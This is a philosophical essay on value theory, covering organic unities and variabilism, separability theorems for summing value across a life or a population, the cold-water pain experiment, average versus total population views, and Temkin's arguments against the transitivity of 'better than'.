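A follower of Moore can instead connect reasons to outcomes. We have reason not to please John because doing so would make the situation worse by 4. That loss is the pleasure's contributory value, so the pleasure can keep its intrinsic value of 4. This view is simple and avoids the double counting, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks every good thing gives us at least some reason to want it where it is. The appeal to reasons therefore depends on whether intrinsic value must guide our response to a part in its actual setting or only our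 response to the part considered alone.

### Why the pleasure and not the pain

The bottom row of the table raises a problem for variabilists that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* credits to Brown. If John's pleasure and Mary's pain together are worse than the sum of their separate values, variabilists have to explain why the pain makes the pleasure bad, rather than the pleasure making the pain worse. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he attributes the extra badness to a state that includes both.

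The variabilist can point out that John's pleasure is an attitude to Mary's pain, while her pain is not an attitude to anything about John. Hurka describes a theory, popular with Moore, Ross and others in the early twentieth century, on which virtue consists in morally appropriate attitudes to other goods and evils. On this theory, compassion is good and malice is bad because of what they respond to. If we evaluate attitudes by their objects, it makes sense for the value of John's pleasure to depend on Mary's pain and not the other way round.

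We can check this by imagining another patient who is in as much pain as Mary but whom nobody is laughing at. If the extra badness belonged to the pain, Mary's pain would be worth −18 and the other patient's −10, although the two pains feel the same and Mary knows nothing about John. It seems more natural to regret the two pains equally and direct the extra disapproval at John's enjoyment.

On some theories, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows about it. Hurka notes that such theories can count it as bad for a man if his colleagues ridicule him behind his back. Similarly, if Mary wants not to be an object of amusement, John's enjoyment may be bad for her. But this adds another state to evaluate, Mary's being mocked, and is no reason to think the pain itself is worse.

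The answer also doesn't apply to every interaction. In Chisholm's example of the two identical paintings, viewing one is not a response to viewing the other. If the two viewings together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, a variabilist has no good reason to reduce the value of only one. She can reduce both equally, or follow Moore and subtract value from the pair as a whole for its lack of variety.

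When one part is a response to the other, the direction of the response can show which part is the better candidate for a change in value, but the evaluator still has to consider whether that part has changed. Hurka's point about regret, for example, is a reason to think that the pain of punishment doesn't change in value, even though punishment is a response to a crime.

### What happens to the isolation test

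If invariabilism is true, an evaluator who correctly judges that a pleasure is worth 4 when she imagines it alone can enter 4 wherever that pleasure occurs. But if variabilism is true, the same pleasure may have a different value in other settings, so she has learned only what it is worth in one very unusual setting.

Hurka says that Moore's method was meant to keep relational properties from affecting judgements of intrinsic value, but a variabilist thinks some of them should. Chisholm's later version has the same limitation, because contemplating "John is pleased" without its circumstances leaves out Mary, just as an empty world does. Zimmerman acknowledges that this version is hard to reconcile with the view that value depends on context, though he allows that some other method might work instead.

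One such method keeps Mary's pain fixed and compares John's enjoying it with his being indifferent to it. On the figures above, the situation is worse by 4 when he enjoys it. But this comparison gives the pleasure's contributory value, which Moore agrees is −4. The evaluator can take −4 as the pleasure's own value only if she has already decided that the pain keeps its value and that the combination itself contributes nothing.

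An evaluator might try to restore the isolation test by applying it to a larger unit, John's enjoyment of Mary's pain. But that unit has a context too. Suppose Mary is in prison for attacking John, and he is pleased because he thinks she is getting what she deserves. Someone who called his enjoyment bad may now want to reconsider. Moore can say that John's enjoyment of Mary's pain keeps its original value and that the larger whole, which includes the attack, has an additional value, while a variabilist can say that the value of the enjoyment of her pain has itself changed. For the variabilist, enlarging the unit doesn't solve the problem until the unit includes everything that could affect the verdict.

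Moore's advantage here is smaller than it first appears, because both he and a variabilist have to make a new judgement before they can give the total value of a combination they have never considered. Moore knows the values of the parts but not what the combination will add, while the variabilist doesn't yet know what values the parts have in that combination.

A variabilist can still start from the verdict on a part in isolation and note what changes it. For example, she might record that pleasure is good unless it is pleasure in someone else's undeserved pain. She then applies a rule instead of a fixed number, and the rule's reliability depends on the range of cases she has tested it on.

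### When the choice matters in practice

The three rows of the table have the same total for the original case, but an evaluator who applies them to a new case can get different totals. Suppose John enjoys Mary's pain twice as much, so his pleasure alone would be worth 8. If the evaluator carries over −8 as the value of the combination, she gets 8 − 10 − 8, or −10, so John's greater enjoyment seems to have made the outcome better. She gets the same total if she carries over −18 as the value of the pain. But if she recorded that pleasure in another's pain is as bad as it would otherwise be good, she gets −8 − 10, or −18.

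Hurka's claim about equivalence still holds, because Moore could say that the combination is now worth −16, which also gives a total of −18. But he would have to notice that the figure needs changing. So someone who thinks more intense malice is worse will make fewer mistakes if she attaches the change to the pleasure, or at least makes the combination's value depend on the pleasure's intensity.

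The choice also matters when we assess a person and not just an outcome. Suppose John takes pleasure in Mary's pain but didn't cause it. If his pleasure is good and the badness belongs only to a whole that includes her pain, an evaluator who looks at his state of mind alone will find nothing to criticise. To explain what is wrong with John, the evaluator has to count the pleasure itself as bad or evaluate it together with what he is pleased about.

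Regret can affect what we do as well as how we feel. In the punishment example, suppose a judge could do justice equally well with a milder sentence, so that the criminal's pain was worth −3 instead of −6. The total would be −20 − 3 + 10 = −13, which is better than −16. A judge who regards deserved pain as bad has an obvious reason to look for the milder sentence. A judge who counts the pain as a good worth 4 may not think to look, even though she would agree about the totals if she compared the two sentences.

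If an evaluator has already judged outcomes as wholes, this choice doesn't affect how she ranks them. Suppose she assigns 0 to the outcome with neither John's pleasure nor Mary's pain, 4 to the pleasure alone, −10 to the pain alone, and −14 to John's malicious enjoyment of Mary's pain. The pleasure and pain alone add up to −6, so the combination contributes another −8. The ranking is the same whether she records that −8 as a change in a part's value or as value added to the whole, provided she counts it only once.

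## Valuing moments within lives and lives within populations

An evaluator can judge John's pleasure and Mary's pain together, but she can't do the same for every combination of days in a life or people in a population. Instead, she usually adds up the values of the individual days or people. A theorem from mathematical economics gives conditions under which a sum ranks the outcomes correctly.

### The theorem behind adding

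Gérard Debreu proved the theorem in 1960, and W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that using it requires fewer checks than it seems to. The philosopher John Broome later applied it to ethics, where the components of an outcome might be the times in a life or the people in a population.

Suppose we describe each life by its well-being in each of *n* decades. Well-being in each decade can take any value in some range, whatever the other decades are like. We can rank any two lives, and the ranking is transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If the ranking is also continuous and fully separable, and at least three decades are relevant to it, then there is a function *f* for each decade such that

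(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is at least as good as (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) if and only if *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ) ≥ *f*₁(*y*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*y*ₙ).

Continuity means that if A is better than B, any outcome close enough to A is also better than B. Someone breaks this condition if she thinks that no amount of comfort can make up for even the smallest loss of virtue. She ranks a slightly more virtuous life above a far more comfortable one, however small the difference in virtue, but ranks the more comfortable life higher if the two are equally virtuous. Her ranking may be fully separable, but no sum of real numbers can represent it.

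A decade is relevant if changing it alone sometimes makes a life better or worse. Full separability applies to groups of decades as well as single ones. If we vary some decades and hold the rest fixed, the ranking of the resulting lives must not depend on the levels at which we fix the rest.

Three relevant components are required because, with only two, each can be separable from the other even when no sum of separate values fits the ranking. Suppose a two-day holiday is worth the sum of its daily scores plus a bonus equal to the lower score. Improving either day always makes the holiday better, so each day is separable from the other. Scores of 0 and 4 tie with 2 and 1, since both holidays are worth 4, and scores of 2 and 6 tie with 3 and 4, since both are worth 10. If the ranking could be represented by adding a value for each day, we could add these two ties together and cancel the shared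 terms, which would imply that 0 and 6 tie with 3 and 1. But those holidays are worth 6 and 5.

With a third day, the interaction violates separability. Suppose the bonus added to the sum of the scores is the lowest of the three, and compare a holiday that starts with days of 0 and 5 to one that starts with days of 2 and 2. If the third day scores 0, the totals are 5 and 4. If it scores 10, they are 15 and 16. Which start is better therefore depends on the third day's score.

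Gorman showed that, under mild conditions, if two overlapping groups of components are each separable, then so are their overlap, their union and the part of each group outside the other. An evaluator therefore has fewer groups to check. In a life of three decades, for example, if the first two decades are separable as a group and so are the last two, then every group of decades is separable.

The theorem allows the functions to differ between decades and to differ from well-being itself. An evaluator could count later decades double, or add the square roots of well-being to give more weight to improvements at low levels. Both rankings are additive in the theorem's sense.

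### Whether the order of a life matters

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives that contain equal amounts of momentary well-being (how well a person is doing at a given moment). One starts with a deprived childhood and rises through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the first a better life for the person living it. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, uses the name "shape of a life hypothesis" for the idea that an upward slope makes a life better.

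This judgement conflicts with simply adding up momentary well-being, but not with separability. If three decades score 2, 4 and 6 and we give them weights of 1, 2 and 3, the rising life is worth 28, while a life with the same scores in reverse order is worth 20. Michael Slote explained the preference in roughly this way, using an example of two politicians that Velleman discusses. One politician gains power late after years of failure, and the other gains it young and then loses it for good. Slote thought the first more fortunate because we naturally give more weight to what happens late in life.

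Velleman agrees about the politicians but rejects the explanation. Suppose a politician can choose ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent until he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise and the earlier success would be followed by a sudden decline.

If that is right, separability fails. Suppose the value of a life is the sum of the values of its decades, plus 5 if each decade is better than the one before. We then compare two ways of spending the last two decades.

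| First decade | Then 4 and 6 | Then 6 and 5 | Better ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 13 | 4 and 6 |
| 9 | 19 | 20 | 6 and 5 |

The first decade is over either way, yet it determines which future is better.

Some of Velleman's cases compare two lives with the same well-being at every moment. A politician's years of toil might end when he wins an election or when he wins the lottery and retires. Even if both bring him the same well-being from then on, the election makes his struggles a good investment, whereas the lottery makes them superfluous. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage might become the foundation for happier years together, or end in divorce and an equally happy second marriage. Velleman thinks the unhappy years count differently in the two lives because later events change their meaning. No formula that uses only levels of well-being, however complicated, can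 distinguish such lives.

Velleman supposes that throughout the bad years, the person also wanted to start again with someone else. She never acted on this wish, but it was as strong as her desire for her first marriage to succeed. Each ending then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which her efforts make the marriage succeed, so his preference doesn't depend on her fulfilling more of her desires.

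Critics suspect that people who prefer the rising life haven't imagined equal amounts of well-being, perhaps because they assume that the joys and miseries of adulthood are more intense than those of childhood. The reply about variety that Heathwood reports also applies to an upward trend, since success may feel better after hardship. Velleman answers that people asked to explain their preference would cite the improvement itself. Their explanation would be weak evidence, since people can be wrong about why they prefer something. The marriage example is harder to dismiss because the trend is the same in both versions.

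Velleman also argues that if a life's value were the sum of the values of its moments, a bad childhood would permanently lower the highest total the life could reach. We don't think this when we read the opening chapters of a biography. But someone who believes the values add up can accept this consequence and say that readers overlook it because so many years are still to come.

Another response is to keep the sum but change the values being added. *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments, with an account of momentary well-being meant to capture features that standard versions miss. An evaluator could, for instance, give the years of strife a higher score if the marriage later succeeds. Like a variabilist, she would then get the right total but could not rely on the theorem, because she could no longer vary the early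 scores independently of later events.

The value of an extra year may also depend on how long the life is. Chappell imagines a 25-year-old who can either die at 75 or take an even chance of living to 125 or dying at once. Both options offer an average of 50 more years, so they are equally good if every year is equally good and we judge gambles by their average value. Chappell thinks the 25-year-old should choose to die at 75, because the most important goals would fit into the first 50 years. But someone with one year left might reasonably value 20 extra years more than 20 times as much as that one year, if the extra time would let her raise a family.

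### An experiment with cold water

Velleman relies on judgements about imagined lives. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports a study of people judging episodes they had just lived through. In a short trial, 32 male students at the University of California each kept a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15 °C. Most still found the warmer water painful, but less so. The order of the trials and the hand used first varied between participants.

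The students expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. They had recorded their discomfort throughout both trials on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, and the long trial's average fell by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a replication without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

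These choices break what Kahneman and colleagues call "temporal monotonicity", the rule that adding moments of pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse. They explain the choices by proposing that people judge an episode by roughly averaging its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, participants read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given at five-minute intervals. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total (19 against 15) but a lower average of its worst and last ratings (6 against 8).

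Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would rather have kept his hand in the slowly warming water.

Chappell thinks we should instead give up temporal monotonicity and believe the students when they say that the milder ending made the whole experience less unpleasant. When a person's wish at each moment for pain to stop conflicts with his considered view of the whole experience, we usually trust the considered view. Kahneman and colleagues say that most students were simply wrong to report that the long trial had caused less overall discomfort. Chappell replies that the students probably meant the quality of the episode as a whole, not the total discomfort of its moments. He concedes that these arguments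 end in a stalemate.

The evidence favours the view that the students' choice was a mistake, at least in this experiment. The towel question is also a choice between whole episodes, 60 seconds of pain or 90, so we can't dismiss the answer as a momentary wish. Most students also said that the long trial had been less cold at its most extreme moment, although both trials had started at the same temperature. Their choices were only weakly related to their judgements of which trial had lasted longer, with a correlation of 0.16. Someone who judges a whole episode should take its length into account, even if he decides that a gentle ending matters more. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

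Chappell also questions whether clock time is the right measure of how long a pain lasts. If a groggy patient's moments in surgery all blur together, four hours may be no worse for him than two. This would be a reason to discount repeated moments, but it doesn't apply to the cold water case, since the last 30 seconds felt different from the first 60.

The experiment gives an evaluator a reason to check that a judgement about a whole hasn't come from one or two vivid moments. It doesn't refute Velleman, whose examples don't depend on a faulty memory. Kahneman and colleagues also raise a practical question that is still open, which is whether a doctor may add a period of diminishing pain to a procedure just to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but many who had tried both versions would choose the longer one again.

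### Adding one life to a population

If we value an episode by averaging its worst and last moments, additional pain can improve it. Averaging across people has a similar effect. On the average view, the value of a population is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose we can add a person whose life would be worth 10 to her, without affecting anyone else.

| Existing people | Average before | Average after | Change in the total |
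|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 20 | 20 | about 19.90 | +10 |
| 100 at 5 | 5 | about 5.05 | +10 |

The same life makes the first population worse and the second better. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, it makes both better by 10.

People consider alternatives to the total view because, on that view, having more people can make up for each person having a worse life. For example, 2,001 people with welfare 1 each have a higher total than 100 people with welfare 20 each. More generally, the total view implies that any flourishing population would be worse than a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion".

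Chappell avoids this conclusion by rejecting a premise of Parfit's mere addition paradox, that adding a good life never makes things worse. Mediocre lives may spoil the overall shape of a flourishing world, just as mediocre paintings may spoil a collection of masterpieces. But he considers the average view crude. If only 100 people existed, all extremely well off, adding more good lives could improve the world even if it lowered the average, partly because the world would be more diverse.

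Chappell also considers the principle that lives and experiences count for less the less distinct they are. If most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, their suffering would count for less than we might expect, which he finds disconcerting. He says our resistance to such discounts comes from ordinary cases, where individuals differ. But a hen's pain seems no less bad for her because another hen feels the same, and Chappell doesn't decide whether to accept the principle.

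Views that give weight to the average face a further difficulty. According to Chappell, Michael Huemer has proved that they sometimes imply that it is better to add unhappy people than a larger number of happy ones. Adding one person at −10 to 100 people at 20 lowers the average to about 19.70, while adding 50 people at 10 lowers it to about 16.67. Chappell replies that the difference between a life barely worth living and one barely not worth living can be tiny, so we shouldn't put much weight on which side of the line a life falls. That is a good reply for lives close to zero, but not for a life at −10.

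### Whether ancient Egyptians should matter

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child whose life would be worth 10. There are 100 other people alive, whose lives are each worth 12, and 100 people lived in ancient Egypt. If the Egyptians' lives were each worth 5, the average before the birth is 8.5 and the child raises it. If they were each worth 20, the average is 16 and the child lowers it. On the average view, whether having the child would make the world better therefore depends on how well the Egyptians lived, which the couple could learn from an archaeologist.

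Most people find this absurd. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) traces the objection to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), and the Egyptian example to Parfit. The objection is that a part of the outcome with no relevant connection to the child helps determine whether her existence is good. It applies regardless of how the Egyptians' lives went.

In *Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) tries to keep averaging while avoiding this result. He assigns each life to the time it starts, averages well-being within each generation and adds up the averages. The Egyptians' average is then the same whether or not the couple have the child, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

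According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, this answers only the most literal version of the objection, because other irrelevant lives still affect the evaluation. Someone in ancient Mexico deciding whether to have a child would still need to know how well off Egyptians of the same generation were. The article also raises the objection that the view can favour an outcome in which everyone is worse off. Suppose one generation has two people, at 10 and 4, and the next has one person, at 2. The averages are 7 and 2, which add up to 9. If the person at 4 is instead born a generation later and everyone's well-being falls by 1, the first generation averages 9 and the second, with people at 3 and 1, averages 2. The sum rises to 11, even though total well-being and the average across all three people both fall.

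A more promising defence lets context matter only between people who stand in some morally significant relation. An evaluator might think it bad for a child to grow up much poorer than her neighbours, without caring how she compares with an Egyptian farmer. This defence gives up full separability but explains why only some other lives are relevant. Chappell's diversity principle has no such limit, so whether a new life adds something distinctive could depend on whether someone in Egypt had already lived one much like it.

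Chappell has an answer to those who say that adding a good life can't be bad because it is bad for nobody. The total view counts failing to create a happy person as a loss, even though nobody exists for whom it is worse, so its defenders must accept that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. This allows concern about the population as a whole, but it doesn't show that distant people are relevant to the couple's decision.

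A defender of the average view could instead average only over people whose lives our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, object that this gives up the simple idea that we should make the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who accept this restricted view can work against each other.

In their example, two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, choose in turn. Ann must add either one person at 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after he chooses. Ben will then add either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann adds the person at 0, Ben ignores that life because it is over and adds the person at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she adds the person at −1, Ben gets a higher average by adding the three people at 5, which gives Ann an average of 3.5. She therefore adds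 the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this result, because Ann's average would then be 3.75 and Ben's would be 5.

### When the unaffected population is very large

Their main result is that many non-additive views rank outcomes nearly the same way additive views do when a choice leaves enough people unaffected. They call these people the "background population".

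The mathematics is simplest for the average view. Let the background contain *N* people with average well-being *c*, and suppose that an option leads to *m* other people whose well-being totals *T*. The overall average is

(*Nc* + *T*) / (*N* + *m*) = *c* + (*T* − *mc*) / (*N* + *m*).

The amount *T* − *mc* is the option's score on a critical-level view, which adds up how far each person's well-being is above or below a fixed level *c*. If *N* is much larger than the number of people each option affects, *N* + *m* is almost the same for every option, so the option with the higher critical-level score also has the higher average.

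For example, suppose ten people are at 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and add 100 people at 1.5. The background population is at 0.

| Background people at 0 | Average if we raise the ten | Average if we add 100 people | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.45 | Raise the ten |
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.40 | Raise the ten |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.39 | Add 100 people |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.144 | Add 100 people |

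The critical-level scores are 20 for raising the ten and 160 for adding the others, so with five or more background people the two views agree. Tarsney and Thomas give the general condition. If option X has the higher critical-level score, the average view also ranks it above Y as long as

*N* > (|X| *V*(Y) − |Y| *V*(X)) / (*V*(X) − *V*(Y)),

where |X| is the number of people affected under X and *V*(X) is its critical-level score. Here that gives 600/140, or about 4.3.

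The background's average well-being must stay the same as its size grows, because that average sets the critical level. If the background people were at 3, the scores would be −10 for raising the ten and −170 for adding 100 people, so raising the ten would be better. The result therefore doesn't remove the objection about the Egyptians, because even with a large background, the couple's child improves the world only if the average well-being of everyone else is below 10. The large background does give the couple a fixed level against which to compare each new life.

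How large the background must be depends on the options, and the result applies only when one option scores strictly higher on the additive view. The theorems cover finite populations. They also cover "variable value" views, which lie between the total and average views because each extra life adds less as the population grows. For these views, there is no general formula for how large the background must be.

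Some egalitarian views also approach an additive view, but only if the whole distribution of well-being in the background stays the same and the measure of inequality changes smoothly with that distribution. One such view subtracts a penalty based on the average gap between pairs of people. If everyone in a large background has a well-being of 10, then on one setting of the penalty, raising someone below 10 by one point adds about 1.5 to the total value, and raising someone above 10 by one point adds about 0.5. The penalty then works like extra weight for people who are worse off.

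One exception is an egalitarian view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If that fraction is 0.9 and there are at least 86 background people at 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes last and counts for almost nothing. As the background grows, this view approaches one on which the smallest benefit to someone worse off outweighs any benefit to someone better off. That limiting view is separable but breaks the theorem's continuity condition, so no sum of ordinary numbers can represent it.

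Tarsney and Thomas think that real background populations are large enough for this to matter. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive today. If there have always been at least 100 billion mammals since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and a tenth of them died each year, then about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since then. Even if we give them less weight for their shorter lives and fewer cortical neurons, the weighted total is about 10¹³.

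A choice that affects the distant future might involve more people than that. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) compare securing a future population of 10¹⁷ people at 2 with raising 10¹⁰ present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background, the average view makes securing the future about twice as valuable. With 10¹³ background individuals at 0, it is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ it is about 40 million times as valuable, close to the figure on the critical-level view. So in this example, a background smaller than the future population makes a large difference, but close agreement with the critical-level view requires a background larger than the future population.

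### Varying what the choice leaves alone

An evaluator can test whether her view is separable by listing the people or times that are the same under both options and then changing them. If her ranking of the options reverses, her view isn't separable. For the couple's decision, she might set the Egyptians' welfare at 0, then at 10, then at 30, and also vary how many there were. For a choice about someone's last two decades, she would vary the earlier part of the life.

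She has to keep the effects of the options constant while she does this. If a different childhood changes how much someone enjoys success later, she has changed the later decades as well as the first. A ranking that never reverses in her trials may still reverse in cases she hasn't tried, though she can use Gorman's result to choose overlapping groups that cover the rest.

If an evaluator finds that her ranking of two options reverses when a part neither option affects is changed, she should ask what connects that part to the choice. Years of struggle can affect the value of a later victory because the victory rewards them. A similar connection between an ancient Egyptian farmer and a child born today is much harder to find. Without a connection, she has good reason to revise the rule that produced the reversal.

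If she keeps the rule, she needs to know how the unaffected people fared, or at least the probable range of their well-being. On the average view, a child at 10 improves the world if everyone else averages between 0 and 8, so an evaluator confident of that range doesn't need the archaeologist's findings. If the range runs from 5 to 20, she can't tell whether having the child would make the world better.

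## Comparing outcomes when the other options affect the ranking

Once the evaluator has valued the people and times in each outcome, she can compare the outcomes. If each outcome has a score, she only needs to rank them by score. Larry Temkin thinks this may be impossible, because an outcome's value can depend on which outcomes she compares it with.

### One score for each outcome

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, calls the usual assumption the Internal Aspects View. On this view, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features and the relations between them. Features of the same outcome can still interact, as virtue and happiness do in Ross's example. Each outcome could then have a single value, such as 1,013 units of goodness, or a range, such as 1,003 to 1,023, if its value is imprecise.

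If A's number is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's, so "better than" is transitive. A third option can't change how A compares with B, because the comparison depends only on their two numbers. Economists call this second property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

On Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in evaluating an outcome, and how much they matter, can depend on the alternative it is compared with. An outcome may have one value when compared with B and another when compared with C. There may be no fact about how good the outcome is by itself, or no such fact that settles how it compares with others.

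His main example is a principle he calls the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, we should do as much good as possible for the people who will exist whatever we choose. People whose existence depends on our choice count only if we harm them, and we harm such a person only if she would have been better off under another available option.

Horta's *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) describes three outcomes that this principle ranks in a circle. The names and figures here are illustrative.

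| Outcome | Pat | Quinn | Rae |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Y | does not exist | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | does not exist | 10 |

Only Quinn exists in both X and Y, and she is better off in Y, so Y is better than X. Similarly, Z is better than Y because Rae is better off in Z, and X is better than Z because Pat is better off in X. This ranking is circular, so it can't be represented by assigning each outcome a number. Yet each outcome contains one person at 10 and one at 5, so someone who ignored their identities would call all three equally good.

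### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's mere addition paradox produces a similar conflict from judgements that many people find natural even without such a principle in mind. In this version, A+ and B contain the same 200 people, including the 100 in A.

| Outcome | Original 100 people | Other 100 people | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | do not exist | 10,000 |
| A+ | 100 each | 40 each | 14,000 |
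| B | 80 each | 80 each | 16,000 |

A+ seems no worse than A. The original people are just as well off, and the extra people have lives worth living and affect nobody else. A+ contains inequality, but the worse-off people would not be better off in A, where they never exist.

B seems better than A+. The original people each lose 20, but the others each gain 40, so total well-being rises by 2,000 and the inequality disappears.

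A seems better than B because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. The original people are also 20 points worse off in B, and on one view Temkin discusses, adding new people can't make up for a loss to people who exist anyway.

If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+. But A+ seemed no worse than A. If A+ is better than A, as Temkin thinks it could be in some versions of the case, the three verdicts form a cycle.

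The total and average views each avoid the conflict by rejecting one of the verdicts. On the total view, B ranks first, then A+, then A, so A is not better than B. On the average view, A ranks first, then B, then A+, so A+ is worse than A.

Counting the inequality in A+ against it in every comparison can also produce the second of these rankings. Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, rejects the view that the same inequality can matter in one comparison and not in another, and so also rejects the argument that "better than" is intransitive. But if the inequality counts in every comparison, it must be bad enough to outweigh 100 lives worth living, although it harms nobody.

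### Ranking the full set

The three verdicts came from three different pairs of options. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield argues that each verdict should specify which options were available. "A is better than B" becomes "A is better than B when A and B are the only options". To test for transitivity, we fix a set of options and check the rankings within it. Temkin's verdicts do not violate transitivity in this sense, because no two of them concern the same set.

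On the Narrow Person-Affecting View, for example, we take each outcome and add up how far each person falls short of the best level she could have had under the available options. If a shortfall of a given size counts equally for everyone, the outcome with the smallest total is best.

| Options available | Shortfall in A | Shortfall in A+ | Shortfall in B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 0 | 0 | not available | A and A+ equal |
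| A+ and B | not available | 4,000 | 2,000 | B better |
| A and B | 0 | not available | 2,000 | A better |
| A, A+ and B | 0 | 4,000 | 2,000 | A, then B, then A+ |

The first three rows reproduce the paradox, but the last row ranks all three outcomes without a cycle. A+ is as good as A when they are the only options, but worse than A when B is also available, because the worse-off people in A+ could then have had 80 instead of 40. Similarly, when X, Y and Z are all available, one person in each could have been 5 points better off, so the three outcomes tie.

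Value can therefore depend on the comparison set without making "better than" intransitive, but a ranking from one set may not hold in another. Handfield notes that if Temkin's verdicts about the pairs are right, an option might even be better than another in one set and worse than it in a different set. We usually assume this can't happen, so giving up the assumption is a loss. But Handfield thinks this is less serious than a cycle within a fixed set, which would make every option in the cycle worse than some other option and leave us unable to choose by asking which is best.

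### From torture to mosquito bites

Ranking the full set helps only if the evaluator has a rule for doing so. Temkin's "spectrum arguments" describe cases where people often have firm views about pairs of outcomes but no rule for ranking them all. The philosopher Stuart Rachels developed the first argument of this kind. One of Temkin's versions goes as follows.

1. Imagine a very long life with 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture. Afterwards the victim takes a pill that removes the memory, and the torture has no other lasting effects.
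2. Compare it with a life in which the pain is slightly less intense but lasts four years. The first life seems better.
3. Compare that life with one in which the pain is slightly milder again but lasts eight years. Once more, the shorter pain seems better.
4. Continue until the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, lasting for most or all of the life. If "better than" is transitive, the first life is better than this one.
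5. Compare the first and last lives directly. The last now seems much better, since 16 bites a month is preferable to 15 bites a month and two years of torture.

Temkin says he has put these comparisons to thousands of people around the world, and estimates that over 95 per cent gave the expected answers. When two pains are close in intensity, people seem to roughly multiply intensity by duration. But they stop doing this when one pain would ruin part of a life and the other would barely affect it.

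He used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that we can't keep transitivity along with both kinds of judgement, and says he doesn't know which to give up.

Handfield shows that such a cycle can arise even when each comparison depends only on the features of the two things being compared, and not on any third option. Suppose we rank the taller of two people higher if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise rank the heavier one higher. Take three people who are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 180, 170 and 160 pounds. The first ranks above the second, and the second above the third, because of their weights. But the third ranks above the first because of his height. Duration and intensity play similar roles in the spectrum.

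This helps clarify a disagreement in a 2014 symposium on Temkin's book. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, argues that the Internal Aspects View can itself lead to failures of transitivity. Two outcomes can have different features and still be equal in value, and he thinks several differences, each too small to affect value, might together affect it. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, answers that if X and Z have different values, Y can't be equal to both, because on the Internal Aspects View Y has only one value. Temkin is right if the view gives each outcome a value of its own. But if it requires only that comparisons depend on the features of the two outcomes, cycles are possible, as the example of height and weight shows.

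### Doubts about the spectrum verdicts

In the same symposium, Horta argues that rejecting transitivity does not solve the problem. Suppose someone must choose one life from the whole spectrum. She might choose a life near the middle, M, because its pain is neither too intense nor too long. But she has already judged the previous life, L, better than M, for the same reason she judges M better than the next life, N. Rejecting transitivity doesn't settle which life she should choose, and if she accepts transitivity, she at least knows that one of her judgments is wrong.

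Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, gives a reason to distrust the verdicts. Studies have found that when options differ in two ways, people give too little weight to the feature on which the options are similar. Neighbouring lives in the spectrum have pains of similar intensity, so people may give too much weight to duration. When they compare the first and last lives, they attend mostly to the huge difference in intensity and may give duration too little weight, as people seemed to in the cold-water experiment.

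Temkin replies by asking whether Voorhoeve would really choose a pain of −596 for four years over one of −597 for two. Voorhoeve points out that if the intensity falls by one point and the duration doubles at each step, the last pain would last longer than the universe has existed. He doubts our judgements about lives much longer than our own, partly because it isn't clear that someone would still be the same person after so long. The spectrum would fit into an ordinary lifetime only if the steps were larger, and then it would be less obvious that the shorter pain is always better.

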